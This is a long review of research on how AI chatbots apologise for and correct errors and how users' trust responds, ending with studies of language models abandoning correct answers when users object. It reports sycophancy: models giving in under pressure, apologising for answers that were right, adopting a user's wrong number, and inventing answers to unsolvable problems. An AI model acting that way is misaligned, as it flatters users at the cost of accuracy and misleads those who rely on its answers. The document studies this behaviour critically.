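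This would also account for the results of *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small online study of 37 people. Participants judged AI agents to be more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents accepted the blame and apologised sincerely than when they blamed others. But an agent can seem intelligent because it apologises well without being any better at the task.

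Another possible explanation is that people judge a colleague and an instrument by different standards. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, Kim and Song (2021) had 193 people play an investment game in which an AI advised them on stocks. The AI was human-like for some players and machine-like for others. According to Pareek and colleagues' summary, trust was repaired better when the human-like AI took the blame and when the machine-like one blamed outside causes. An AI that helps make decisions as part of a team is more like a colleague, while software that estimates weights from images is more like an instrument.

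That explanation is attractive because both views of machines can be right, each about a different kind of machine. But it is hard to apply to current assistants, which hold friendly conversations and also do sums. Users may think of the same product sometimes as a colleague and sometimes as a calculator, so a designer can't easily predict which rule they will apply. Pareek and colleagues did nothing to make their AI seem human, yet some participants credited it with regret as soon as it apologised.

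Looking human or blaming something else for an error did not by itself make an agent more worthy of reliance. An explanation justifies renewed trust when it is true and helps the user judge the next answer. None of these comparisons tested whether people could tell a true explanation from one that merely suited the agent, and if blaming something else increases reliance, a company has an incentive to do it whether or not the explanation is true.

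### Customers who kept using the chatbot

The sharpest contrast between what people said and what they did comes from customer service. In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 people use a chatbot in a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misinterpreted the customer's request or failed to understand it at all. It then tried one of four repairs. Two imitated what a person might do, and the other two showed the customer something of how the system worked.

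| Repair | What the customer got |
|---|---|
| Apology | An expression of regret for the mistake |
| Question | A request to point out where the error was |
| Local explanation | Scores showing which words had influenced the chatbot's interpretation |
| Counterfactual options | Alternatives to choose from |

The apology, the explanation and the options all raised trust compared with no repair, but the question did not. Konopka and Wiesche also found that the chatbot did better when it made the repair itself than when it needed the customer's help. People in ordinary conversation also let speakers correct their own mistakes when possible, and a customer who has just been misunderstood may dislike being asked to work out why.

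Overall, the human-like and system-like repairs did not differ significantly in their effect on trust. A 2026 follow-up article by the same researchers compared the same kinds of repair in a controlled experiment with 261 participants. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, both kinds again restored stated trust to a comparable degree, but significantly more people continued to use the chatbot after the system-like repairs. A company that relied on a trust survey would have missed this difference and might have chosen the apology because it costs less to build.

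One possible reason for the extra use is that the explanation may have made customers better at using the same chatbot. In the university's illustration of a local explanation, the word "jeans" has a score of +0.78, "missing" has +0.65 and "cap" has −0.13. A customer who sees that the chatbot gave the most weight to "jeans" can leave that word out of her next message if her complaint is about the cap. This improves her chances of success even though the chatbot hasn't improved, so it makes sense for her to keep using it. In Lee and See's terms, the explanation gives her process information, which an apology lacks.

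Another possibility is that the explanations kept customers using the chatbot without giving them good reason to trust it. A list of options gives the customer something to click, and clicking one already counts as continued use. Scores with two decimal places may also impress people who do not know what they mean. Continued use is warranted only if the customers who stayed got their problem solved faster or better than they would have with a human agent or the shop's returns page. Continued use alone does not show whether they did, since a chatbot that kept a customer busy for another ten minutes without helping her would also score well.

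Another weakness of the apology in the university's illustration is that the chatbot adds "You're right." This was harmless in the experiment because the researchers had planned the error, so the customer was right. A deployed chatbot that said this after every complaint would sometimes agree with a customer who was wrong.

### Mistakes in a pile of bricks

Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people build LEGO cars with instructions from an assistant based on a language model. A wrong instruction in a physical task can ruin everything built on top of it, whereas a customer can correct a misunderstood shopping request with another message. They wanted to know whether ways of repairing trust that work in a chat window also work for mistakes in a physical task, and whether the timing of the repair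 matters.

People trusted the assistant significantly more if it told them about its mistakes than if it said nothing. Early repairs tended to work better than late ones. In the robot evacuation studies, by contrast, repairs worked better just before people next had to decide whether to follow the robot than right after its mistake. The tasks may account for the difference. If the assistant admits at step five that step four was wrong, the builder can fix the mistake without taking half the car apart, but by step 20 it is too late to avoid that. An early admission doesn't save people in an evacuation any such work, because they don't have to undo the robot's earlier wrong turn.

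Of these repairs, the early admission perhaps most deserves the trust it earns. It is useful even if the assistant becomes no more accurate, because a builder can work well with an assistant that makes mistakes if it reports them in time. The admission gives her reason to trust the assistant more to report its errors, but no reason to expect fewer wrong instructions. A single trust score cannot distinguish these two beliefs.

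Klein and colleagues conclude that communicating failures is important for calibrating trust appropriately, but their result supports only the narrower claim that it raises trust. A builder who came to believe that the assistant would announce every error might stop looking for errors herself, and the unannounced ones would then do her more harm than before. To test calibration, the researchers could have the assistant admit some mistakes but not others, and count how many of the unadmitted ones the builders noticed.

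### Trusting an adviser and still checking

People can also have good reasons to rely on an adviser less than they trust it. Suppose the traveller thinks the assistant is right about buses 66% of the time, that missing the last bus would delay her by two hours, and that checking the timetable takes one minute. If she doesn't check, her expected delay is 34% of two hours, or about 41 minutes. If an apology raises her estimate to 75%, the expected delay is still 30 minutes. Even at 95% it is six minutes, so she should still check.

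By this reasoning, trusting the assistant too much was only part of her mistake after the apology, because no plausible level of trust would have justified not checking the timetable. Conversely, when the question is trivia and a wrong answer does no harm, a person can reasonably accept an answer from a system she only half trusts. A gap between stated trust and reliance therefore doesn't prove that someone is inconsistent, and an apology or admission of error can appropriately raise trust without anyone needing to change what they do.

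Some sudden losses of trust may also be reasonable responses to the seriousness of an error. The University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* describes a survey in which more than 300 working adults read about relying on AI for decisions at work. They tended to forgive a small mistake, especially if the researchers had presented the AI as highly competent. After a major mistake, their trust dropped sharply regardless of the AI's reputation.

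One major error provides little more evidence than one minor error of how often an AI is wrong, but it does show how bad the AI's mistakes can get. A fall in trust of that size may therefore be less excessive than it looks. An employee who had assumed that the worst outcome was a misspelled name, and now knows that it is a lost contract, should check more of the AI's work even if her estimate of its accuracy has barely changed. She may well report this as lower trust, since questionnaires seldom have separate questions about accuracy and consequences.

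Every kind of aversion depends on people noticing that something is wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical pieces of student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the gap between the experts' revised marks and an objective rating was 22% larger under the AI label.

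These experts relied more on the supposed machine than on the supposed human, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. None of the extra reliance was warranted, because the researchers had deliberately made the scores wrong. The experts could see the student's work and had the skill to mark it themselves, so they were much better placed to catch the error than a traveller given a bus time.

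## Experiments on how a chatbot should admit a mistake

Many users miss an AI's errors, so it matters whether and how the system admits them. The earliest experiments on this were about misunderstandings, which users can usually spot. Later ones covered biased advice, invented sources and false health claims, which users may well keep believing.

### Repairing a misunderstanding

Many chatbots of the 2010s sorted each message into one of a fixed set of requests and gave each possible match a confidence score. A low score for every match was a sign that the chatbot might have misunderstood. To study what a chatbot should do next, Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Resilient Chatbots*, had 203 people read pairs of written conversations and choose the chatbot they preferred. In one scenario, a customer asks to add a daughter to a credit card account, and the chatbot mistakes this for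 a request to add a new card.

The chatbot responded in one of eight ways. It could act on its best guess, ask the customer to repeat the request, check its guess before acting, offer a list of options or hand over to a human. The other three responses explained the problem by showing which words the chatbot had relied on or failed to recognise.

Participants preferred the list of options to each of the other seven responses. They liked it because it saved typing, and some valued "none of the above" as a way out. Showing the unrecognised words came second. Handing over to a human came last when the customer's next attempt succeeded, but second when it failed.

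None of the eight responses was mainly an apology. People wanted help finishing the task. This may also be why more customers in Konopka and Wiesche's study kept using the shop chatbot after it offered options or gave an explanation.

When people talk to each other, they usually let a speaker fix her own sentence. Here the customer was the speaker, but participants wanted the chatbot to fix the sentence. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people care less about seeming to be at fault when talking to a machine, and that clicking is easier than rephrasing. They also point out that a real chatbot may not list the right option.

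This kind of repair works because the customer knows what she meant. The traveller in the ferry example didn't know when the ferry left, so a list of possible times would not have helped her.

### Accepting blame and sounding sincere

*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* varied only the apology that a voice assistant gave after correcting its mistake. Each participant shopped with five simulated assistants. Every assistant confused two meanings of a word, for example a hair bow and an archery bow. When the shopper objected, the assistant said "Let's try that again" and found the right item.

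One assistant did not apologise or explain the error. The other four apologised, either seriously or with a joke, and either admitted that they had trouble with words that sound the same or blamed an update by the engineering team. Participants rated how likeable each assistant was on a five-point scale.

| Response after fixing the order | Likeability |
|---|---|
| Serious apology, accepts blame | 4.26 |
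| No apology | 3.81 |
| Joking apology, accepts blame | 3.68 |
| Serious apology, blames engineers | 3.60 |
| Joking apology, blames engineers | 3.49 |

The serious apology that accepted blame ranked first, and no apology ranked second. People were more willing to reuse the assistant that didn't apologise (3.81) than the one that seriously apologised and blamed the engineers (3.24). The top-ranked apology did not score significantly higher than no apology on satisfaction, perceived intelligence or willingness to use the assistant again. All five assistants had already fixed the order, so there may have been little left for an apology to repair.

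The researchers asked people whether each assistant had acknowledged the mistake as its own. The joking assistant that accepted blame scored 3.81 and the serious one scored 4.57, so the joke seems to have made the admission less clear. The researchers did not ask about trust. They also did not check whether people found the serious apology more sincere, and relied on an earlier study of smart speakers for that.

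The assistants that accepted blame also gave shoppers a useful warning. A shopper who hears that an assistant confuses words that sound the same knows to check the "bow" in her next order, which she wouldn't know from hearing about an engineering update. Participants may have preferred these assistants as much for the warning as for the acceptance of blame. Testing an assistant that accepted blame without giving a reason would have helped to separate the two effects.

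People judge how sincere a machine sounds whether or not it can be sincere. In *Two is better than one*, Okada, Kimoto and colleagues (2023) built on earlier findings that an apology seems more sincere when it requires a sacrifice from the apologiser. They had a second robot join in the apology to make the sacrifice seem greater, and people preferred the apology from two robots. But the second robot's apology is not evidence that the first will make fewer mistakes.

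In some settings people want very little apology. *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (2024) asked users of a robot well-being coach how it should respond to 12 mistakes that they had suggested, such as misunderstanding them or asking generic questions. Users could choose more than one response, and they chose a brief apology 48 times, doing nothing 32 times, an empathic response 15 times, instructions for use 10 times and a technical explanation 6 times. One user thought that the robot should just continue the session after a small error.

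Some advice on tone comes from tests graded by language models rather than experiments with people. In *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, Hill, Owen and Hough (2026) wrote instructions for matching how a chatbot recovers from a mistake to its task, such as warmly for emotional support and politely for correcting grammar. Replies that followed the instructions scored 76.7% and ordinary replies 48.9%, but the graders had different guidance for the two sets.

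A bigger problem is that Hill and colleagues told the chatbot "I don't think that is right" whether or not it had made an error, then graded it partly on how well it identified the error. A chatbot that correctly stood by its answer could therefore have lost marks, so training a model to score well on this test might teach it to abandon correct answers when challenged.

### Three apologies for three kinds of error

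*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with *Chatbot apologies*, examined which apologies people prefer. Its 162 participants saw conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching to her although she has said she likes problem solving. In another, it invents an article about mindfulness. In the third, it gets the time of a reservation wrong because of a time-zone mix-up.

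In each exchange, a user named Alice objected to the chatbot's error, and the chatbot apologised and gave her a good answer. The apology was rote, explanatory or empathic. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry", the explanatory one added a cause for the error, and the empathic one described how the error might have affected her. Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose one, making 1,326 choices in all.

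The table gives the order of preference for each error and a p-value for each gap. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if people had no real preference. Because each error involved three comparisons, the researchers counted a gap as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.017.

| Error | Order of preference | First vs second | First vs third | Second vs third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
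| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.005 |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | 0.001 | <0.001 | 0.333 |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | 0.205 | 0.040 | 0.434 |

When the chatbot gave the wrong time, participants showed a clear order of preference among the three apologies. When it gave biased advice, they clearly preferred the empathic apology to the other two. Some participants heard the explanatory apology, which traced the advice to biases in the training data, as an excuse. When the chatbot invented an article, none of the differences in preference was significant.

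Ashktorab and colleagues think people may be unsure what to expect after a chatbot invents a source, because this has few parallels in human conversation. The explanations also differed in usefulness. From "I didn't account for the time zone", Alice could work out which other answers to check. After inventing the article, the chatbot said that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without verifying them. That is true of practically everything it writes, so it doesn't help her identify the answers that are likely to be wrong.

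These choices don't show that any of the apologies increased trust. Participants had to pick one of two messages, and saying nothing was never an option, so they may have disliked both and picked the one they disliked less. The researchers did ask whether people would trust the chatbot's next answer, but they compared the responses by type of error, not by type of apology. People were more willing to trust the next answer after the chatbot gave the wrong time than after it gave biased advice or invented an article.

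People can also prefer a reply that rightly makes them trust the chatbot less. If Alice believes the chatbot's explanation for inventing an article, she should be more suspicious of the next one it recommends, and she may be glad of the warning. A company that ranked apologies by popularity couldn't tell this reaction from renewed trust. Participants also never had to act on another answer from the chatbot, because each conversation ended with Alice satisfied.

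People's preference for an apology may not predict how well it restores their trust. People who credited chatbots with less agency were more likely to choose the empathic apology. But *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* found that the warehouse robot's apologies worked better on people who thought it had conscious experience. The two questionnaires measured different things, so this comparison is only a hint.

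Preferences still matter because people have to read an admission to learn from it. Among those who picked the rote apology, 61% gave its brevity as a reason, while about half of those who picked the explanatory one said they appreciated the explanation. A single sentence explaining the cause of the mistake might satisfy both groups.

### A friendly chatbot that corrects itself

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, came closer to the traveller's situation, because their chatbot said something false that sounded quite plausible. They recruited 120 people to talk to the chatbot, Drew, which they had designed to be friendly. Drew asked people about their days and favourite dishes and said it liked Italian food.

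Drew then passed on a health myth, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim and chatted with Drew a little more. They then got a correction from Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr Kerry, rated their belief again, and finally rated Drew. All the ratings below use seven-point scales.

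| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections worked, and the differences in belief were not significant. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a real difference of more than half a point, so saying the corrections worked "equally well" is a little too strong. The differences in how people rated Drew were significant. Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. In the Dr Kerry group, one person decided that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

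Sen and Lee conclude that social chatbots should correct their own mistakes rather than leave the correction to anyone else, but they did not test a correction from a person. Two experiments in *Who did what and when?* give a reason for caution, because customers were less satisfied when a chatbot tried to make up for a service failure than when a human employee did, especially if the chatbot's response was symbolic rather than economic.

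### Did the error damage Drew's credibility?

Sen and Lee measured belief before and after the correction but trust only at the end, and they had no group in which Drew made no error. Their data therefore cannot show that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility, as they claim. Drew's trust score of 5.59 could be lower than, equal to, or higher than it would have been without the myth. Some participants in the self-correction group said their trust had not fully returned.

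An experiment on trust between people included the missing group, in which no violation occurred. In *Apologies Repair Trust via Perceived Trustworthiness and Negative Emotions*, participants rated their counterpart's trustworthiness at 4.12 on average when there had been no violation, 3.56 after a violation and an apology, and 3.13 after a violation without an apology. The apology made up a bit less than half of the loss. Without the no-violation group, a reader could have mistaken 3.56 for undamaged trust.

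Eighteen of the 120 people recruited are also missing from the analysis, and Sen and Lee do not explain why. They report 99 degrees of freedom for their main comparisons, which with three groups means 102 participants. They recruited 40 people for each group, but their other statistics imply 33 in the self-correction group, 33 in the Dr Kerry group and 36 in the web page group.

By a rough calculation, the seven people missing from the self-correction group would have had to rate Drew's trustworthiness at about 1 out of 7 to eliminate that group's lead over the Dr Kerry group, which is unlikely. But if they had rated it at about 4, the lead would no longer have been statistically significant. The direction of the difference is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

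Only the self-correction group had a conversation in which Drew corrected the error. Drew asked people for their reasons, challenged them with accurate evidence and invited them to reconsider. Some of the higher expertise rating may therefore reflect a good explanation of nutrition or sleep rather than the admission of a mistake. Sen and Lee could have tested this by having Drew explain some other health topic well and leaving the correction to the web page.

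Their second main finding was that when Drew corrected itself, people who reported telling it more about themselves changed their minds more, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation was −0.12 in the Dr Kerry group and −0.02 in the web page group. Sen and Lee infer that a bond with a chatbot makes its corrections more effective.

The evidence for this is thin. The correlation in the self-correction group differs from the one in the Dr Kerry group with a p-value of 0.045, and from the one in the web page group with a p-value of about 0.09. However, a model that Sen and Lee fitted across the groups supports the pattern.

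They also report that four measures of the relationship explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change after self-correction. That figure appears to come from a model without an intercept, so it counts variation from zero rather than from the average change. Predicting the average fall in belief for everyone would score about 75% by this method. By the usual method, the four measures explain closer to 30% of the variation.

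Being persuaded by Drew may also have made participants feel closer to it, since they filled in the closeness questionnaire after the correction. This would explain why the link appeared only when Drew did the persuading. Giving the questionnaire just before the correction would have helped to test this explanation.

If closeness does make corrections more persuasive, it could also make people more likely to believe a chatbot that gives in and replaces a true claim with a false one. One participant in the web page group suspected that Drew had seemed credible only because it was so pleasant. Sen and Lee recommend small talk as groundwork for later corrections, but for calibrated trust, people's beliefs should depend on the evidence they are given and not on how much they like the chatbot.

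### Should a source gain credit for admitting an error?

Correcting an error can make an agent seem more helpful than making no error at all. Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, studied customer service agents who corrected their own typing errors. In one experiment, 301 people imagined a problem with their phone company and saw a greeting from an agent. They expected the agent to be more helpful if it had typed "esle" and corrected it to "else" (5.12 out of 7) than if it had typed everything correctly (4.02).

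Correcting a typo is weak evidence that an agent can sort out a phone bill. In a live chat with a different task, the corrected typo made the agent seem more human but not significantly more helpful. It still made the agent seem more human when people knew they were dealing with a chatbot, though the effect was weaker. A company can program typos and corrections cheaply, and Bluvstein and colleagues say they do not intend their results to be used to manipulate customers.

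There is still a good case for rating a source more highly when it catches its own mistakes, because noticing errors is a useful ability. Suppose an assistant's first answers are wrong 20% of the time, but it notices and corrects half of these errors before the user acts. The user is left with wrong answers 10% of the time, compared with 15% for an assistant that makes fewer errors at first but never notices them.

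The benefit depends on the assistant not changing its right answers. If it also "corrects" one in ten of those, another 8% of all its answers become wrong, bringing the user's total to 18%. The assistant that never corrects itself would then be the better choice. How well language models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones is therefore crucial. Drew provides no evidence on this, because Sen and Lee scripted both the myth and the correction.

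A user who sees a single correction has to estimate how often the assistant errs and how often it catches its errors. She can estimate both with the warehouse checker's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For example, an assistant might give nine right answers and then a wrong one. Before the wrong answer, the user would put the error rate at 1/11 and, having never seen an error, the chance that the assistant catches one at 1/2. She should therefore expect about 4.5% of its answers to be wrong and go uncorrected.

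| What happens next | Estimated error rate | Estimated chance of catching an error | Wrong answers left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant corrects itself | 2/12 | 2/3 | 5.6% |
| Someone else has to correct it | 2/12 | 1/3 | 11.1% |

A user should trust an assistant that corrected itself much more than one that someone else had to correct, but slightly less than she did before the error. By this reasoning, the people who rated Drew higher after it corrected itself may well have been right. Any who trusted it more than they had before the myth probably trusted it too much.

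One participant's reason was that the correction showed Drew was honest, which would be a fair inference about a chatbot that had found its own mistake. Another said that Drew learns and updates its sources when it is wrong. Nothing in the conversation showed that, and anyone who believed it would have no reason to expect Drew to repeat the myth to the next user.

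## Tests of what language models do when a user objects

In most of the experiments so far, researchers scripted both the error and the apology. In deployment, neither is scripted, and the user who objects may be wrong. The value of a model's apologies therefore depends on how well it distinguishes correct objections from mistaken ones.

The main worry is that the model will abandon a correct answer. This is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy. Sycophancy comes partly from training, because the people who rate a model's replies sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. In an early test, the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues let models answer and then asked them "Are you sure?" The models reversed their answers about 46% of the time and accuracy fell by 17% on average, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic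 Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026).

### What models say when a user objects

Alnasser and colleagues coded several features of each reply separately, because counting reversals misses much of what a reply contains. They wrote 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, which asked for a fact, an explanation or advice. After each answer, a scripted user objected that the claim was false, that it lacked evidence, that it contradicted established knowledge, that the model was incompetent, that the model had no right to give advice, or that the advice could do harm. Each objection came in a mild, a medium and a strong version. The 14 models received 2,310 objections each and produced 32,340 replies in total.

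| Feature of the reply | Result across all replies |
|---|---|
| What happened to the claim | Kept 65%, modified 18%, abandoned 15%, replaced 1.5% |
| Who had authority | The model 75%, an outside expert or the user 25% |
| How it handled the disagreement | Validated the user 85%, neutral 13%, pushed back 2% |
| What support it offered | Reasoning 56%, a named source 12%, neither 32% |

In a typical reply, the model told the user that they had a point and then repeated its claim. About 33% of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. In one case, a user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model replied that the user was right, repeated that the Wall fell in 1989 and apologised for the error.

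Some changes were probably improvements. One model had suggested painkillers to someone who had migraines three or four times a week. When the user said this advice could cause harm, the model apologised and said migraines this frequent needed professional evaluation. Models referred the user to an outside authority in 57% of replies about health advice, compared with 6% of replies about facts. A referral can be sensible or evasive, and the coding does not distinguish the two.

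The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and DeepSeek 7B, a much smaller and older model, in 40%. But capability does not explain the whole pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Alnasser and colleagues put in their most capable group, was about as unlikely to keep its claims as two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When these three apologised, they usually changed the claim as well, whereas Grok 4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral 7B each kept the claim more than 85% of the time they apologised.

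### How much an apology tells the user

These rates make it possible to calculate how informative an apology is. The numbers for 1,000 typical replies would be as follows, where a "changed" claim is one that was modified, abandoned or replaced.

| | Claim changed | Claim kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 135 | 192 | 327 |
| No apology | 215 | 458 | 673 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Models apologised in 39% of the replies that changed the claim (135 out of 350) and in 30% of those that kept it (192 out of 650). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, compared with 4 for the informative apology in the earlier example. A ratio of 1 would mean that an apology gave the user no information about whether the claim had changed. Models changed the claim in 35% of all replies and in 41% of those that contained an apology.

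The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because random coding errors make an apology look less informative than it is. A language model did the coding, and it agreed with a human expert on 97% of apologies but only 71% of claim outcomes. Two human experts agreed with each other on only 69% of outcomes, mostly because it is hard to tell when a claim has been modified. The ratio also averages over models that behave very differently, so it may not hold for any one of them.

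Models apologised almost twice as often after strong objections (42.4%) as after mild ones (22.5%), even though a strong objection such as "That's completely false" contains no more evidence of an error than a mild one such as "I don't think that's quite right".

The calculation shows whether a model changed its claim. Alnasser and colleagues did not score whether it should have, but they did check the first answers to the factual questions and found about 96% of them correct. If models apologised after a third of objections to those answers, as they did overall, then at most 4 in every 33 apologies could have been for a real error, and the rest would have been for correct answers. The same check is not possible for explanations and advice, which have no single right answer.

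Over-apologising can also obscure the model's answer. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may not notice that the answer hasn't changed. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a related problem when users make factual errors. Models often mixed corrections with agreement or hedging, and crowdworkers could read such replies as neutral or even as confirming the error.

### Caving compared with correcting

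Questions with known answers show whether a model was right to change its answer. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 difficult math and reasoning problems. They then asked "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, said "You are wrong!" The percentages below come from their counts of right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed, "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed, "You are wrong!" |
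|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 of 200 | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 of 200 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 of 200 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 of 200 | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

After each objection, Gemini lost the smallest share of its right answers and fixed the largest share of its wrong ones. Even so, after "You are wrong!" it lost 14 right answers and fixed only 11 wrong ones. Claude and GPT-5.2 had almost the same accuracy at first, but Claude gave in when the user flatly contradicted it, while GPT-5.2 gave in when the user asked a polite question. *Who Flips?* (2026) likewise found that seven leading models differed greatly in how often they abandoned correct answers, even when their accuracy was similar.

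The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because a wrong answer counts as fixed only if it changes to the one right answer, while a right answer can change to any of many wrong ones. A model could assign low confidence to its wrong answers and still rarely fix them because it could not solve the problems. Gemini also had only 31 wrong answers to fix.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for when it is worth objecting. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers that the model drops after an objection, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The objection then changes accuracy by

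(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only if *a* is less than *c* / (*c* + *k*). This is just bookkeeping, but it has an awkward consequence for good models. If a model is right 96% of the time, routinely asking "Are you sure?" will make its answers worse unless it corrects wrong answers more than 24 times as readily as it drops right ones. Gemini's ratio for that question was about 19, although it would probably cave less often on easier problems.

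Lee also found that tests can make models look worse by cutting their replies short. Qwen3-4B, a small model, corrected 12% of its wrong answers when its replies were limited to 96 tokens (word fragments) and 43% when the limit was 1,024. With the higher limit it also dropped more of its right answers, 14% instead of 8%, but overall the objection raised its accuracy by 5.7 points instead of lowering it by 1.3. So even an objection without evidence can improve a model's accuracy if the model has enough room to work through the problem again.

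This does not hold for all small models. The two models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) dropped about 42% of their right answers after an objection and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. OLMo-2 7B, another model Lee tested, opened 80% of its replies by conceding to the user but dropped only 20% of its right answers.

### Why results for the same model disagree

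GPT-5.2 almost never abandoned a claim in one of these studies, and in another it lost more than half of its right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar contrast. It lost 71% of its right answers when Saadat and Nemzer told it that it was wrong, but only about 2% in Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*

Lachenmaier and colleagues studied repair over several turns. They gave five models about 5,100 math word problems, roughly half of which lacked the information needed to solve them. After each answer, the user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether that particular answer was correct, or suggested 36 as the answer, which was always wrong. These objections correspond to increasingly specific ways people initiate repair, from signalling trouble to offering a replacement.

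On solvable problems, Claude and GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) kept at least 98% of their right answers whatever the user asked. GPT-4o also kept about 72% of its wrong answers. Claude kept 57% to 59% of its wrong answers and corrected 12% to 24%, though it had made only about 50 errors.

The two models differed more clearly on the unsolvable problems. At first, each answered more than half of them with a number instead of pointing out that information was missing. When the user only expressed doubt, Claude withdrew 34% to 46% of these invented answers. When the user suggested 36, Claude withdrew only 13%, and it gave 36 as its answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems. GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt the user's number, but it also rarely withdrew its own. A user who had learned to trust GPT-4o when it stood by an answer would therefore have been wrong to do so on these problems.

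Question difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven leading models the same moral questions many times to see how settled each answer was. They then compared replies after an objection with replies to the same conversation without it. Objections changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when a model's earlier answers had been divided than when they had been unanimous. School word problems and well-known facts are mostly settled for these models, unlike the problems Saadat and Nemzer chose.

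The wording of an objection also affects how often a model changes its answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion with some confidence, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than without the objection. A hesitant challenge that offered no opinion raised the rate by only 5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the confident objection raised it by 3 points and the hesitant one by 15. Across ten models, susceptibility to one kind of objection was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other, so a single "caving rate" for a model means little without the objection's wording. Neither objection moved the newer Claude Opus 5, even on questions where its own answers were divided. These were moral questions without an agreed right answer, so that may be firmness or stubbornness.

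### Signs that a model has checked its answer

Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where they could distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to the user. Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies when nobody objected, and in 70% to 91% under most of the civil objections. Between 85% and 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing its working. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

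In a further test, the researchers replaced Sonnet 4.6's own answer with a complete written calculation that was either correct or contained one planted error. The user then disputed the result. With one wording of the objection, the model corrected the flawed calculation in 57% of replies and abandoned the correct one in 6%. With another wording, the figures were 38% and 4%. The model was therefore more than nine times as likely to change its answer when the calculation was wrong. This makes a change of answer much stronger evidence of an error than an apology that is 1.3 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one, though the result comes from one model and 21 arithmetic cases.

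Users can look for a visible recalculation too. An answer that changes after one deserves more trust than an answer that changes after "You're absolutely right". This sign is less useful for a question about a ferry timetable, because the assistant would have to look at the timetable again rather than recalculate.

### Pressure over a longer conversation

Most of these tests stop after one objection. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who keeps pressing over five messages, for example by citing seniority or distress. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and had another language model judge the conversations. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Giving way to pressure was the most common failure and occurred in 33% of conversations on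 average.

Almost all of the failures (94%) came after the model's first reply, so a test of first replies alone would have missed them. The models never made the opposite mistake of refusing to change position when the user supplied good evidence. However, Pulipaka and colleagues selected scenarios likely to cause trouble, so failure rates in everyday use should be lower.

They scored kindness separately, because a model can acknowledge that a user is upset without agreeing with them. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model, but it ignored or mishandled the user's feelings in 26% of the conversations that tested this. GPT-6 Astra had a only slightly higher sycophancy rate, at 27%, and ignored or mishandled feelings in only 1%. A model can evidently be considerate without being much more sycophantic.

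### Whether the error comes back

The ferry assistant corrected itself and then made the same kind of mistake about the bus. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested something similar, though without apologies, by checking whether wrong answers to short factual questions persisted through further conversation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave 81 wrong answers that it repeated when asked once more. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none.

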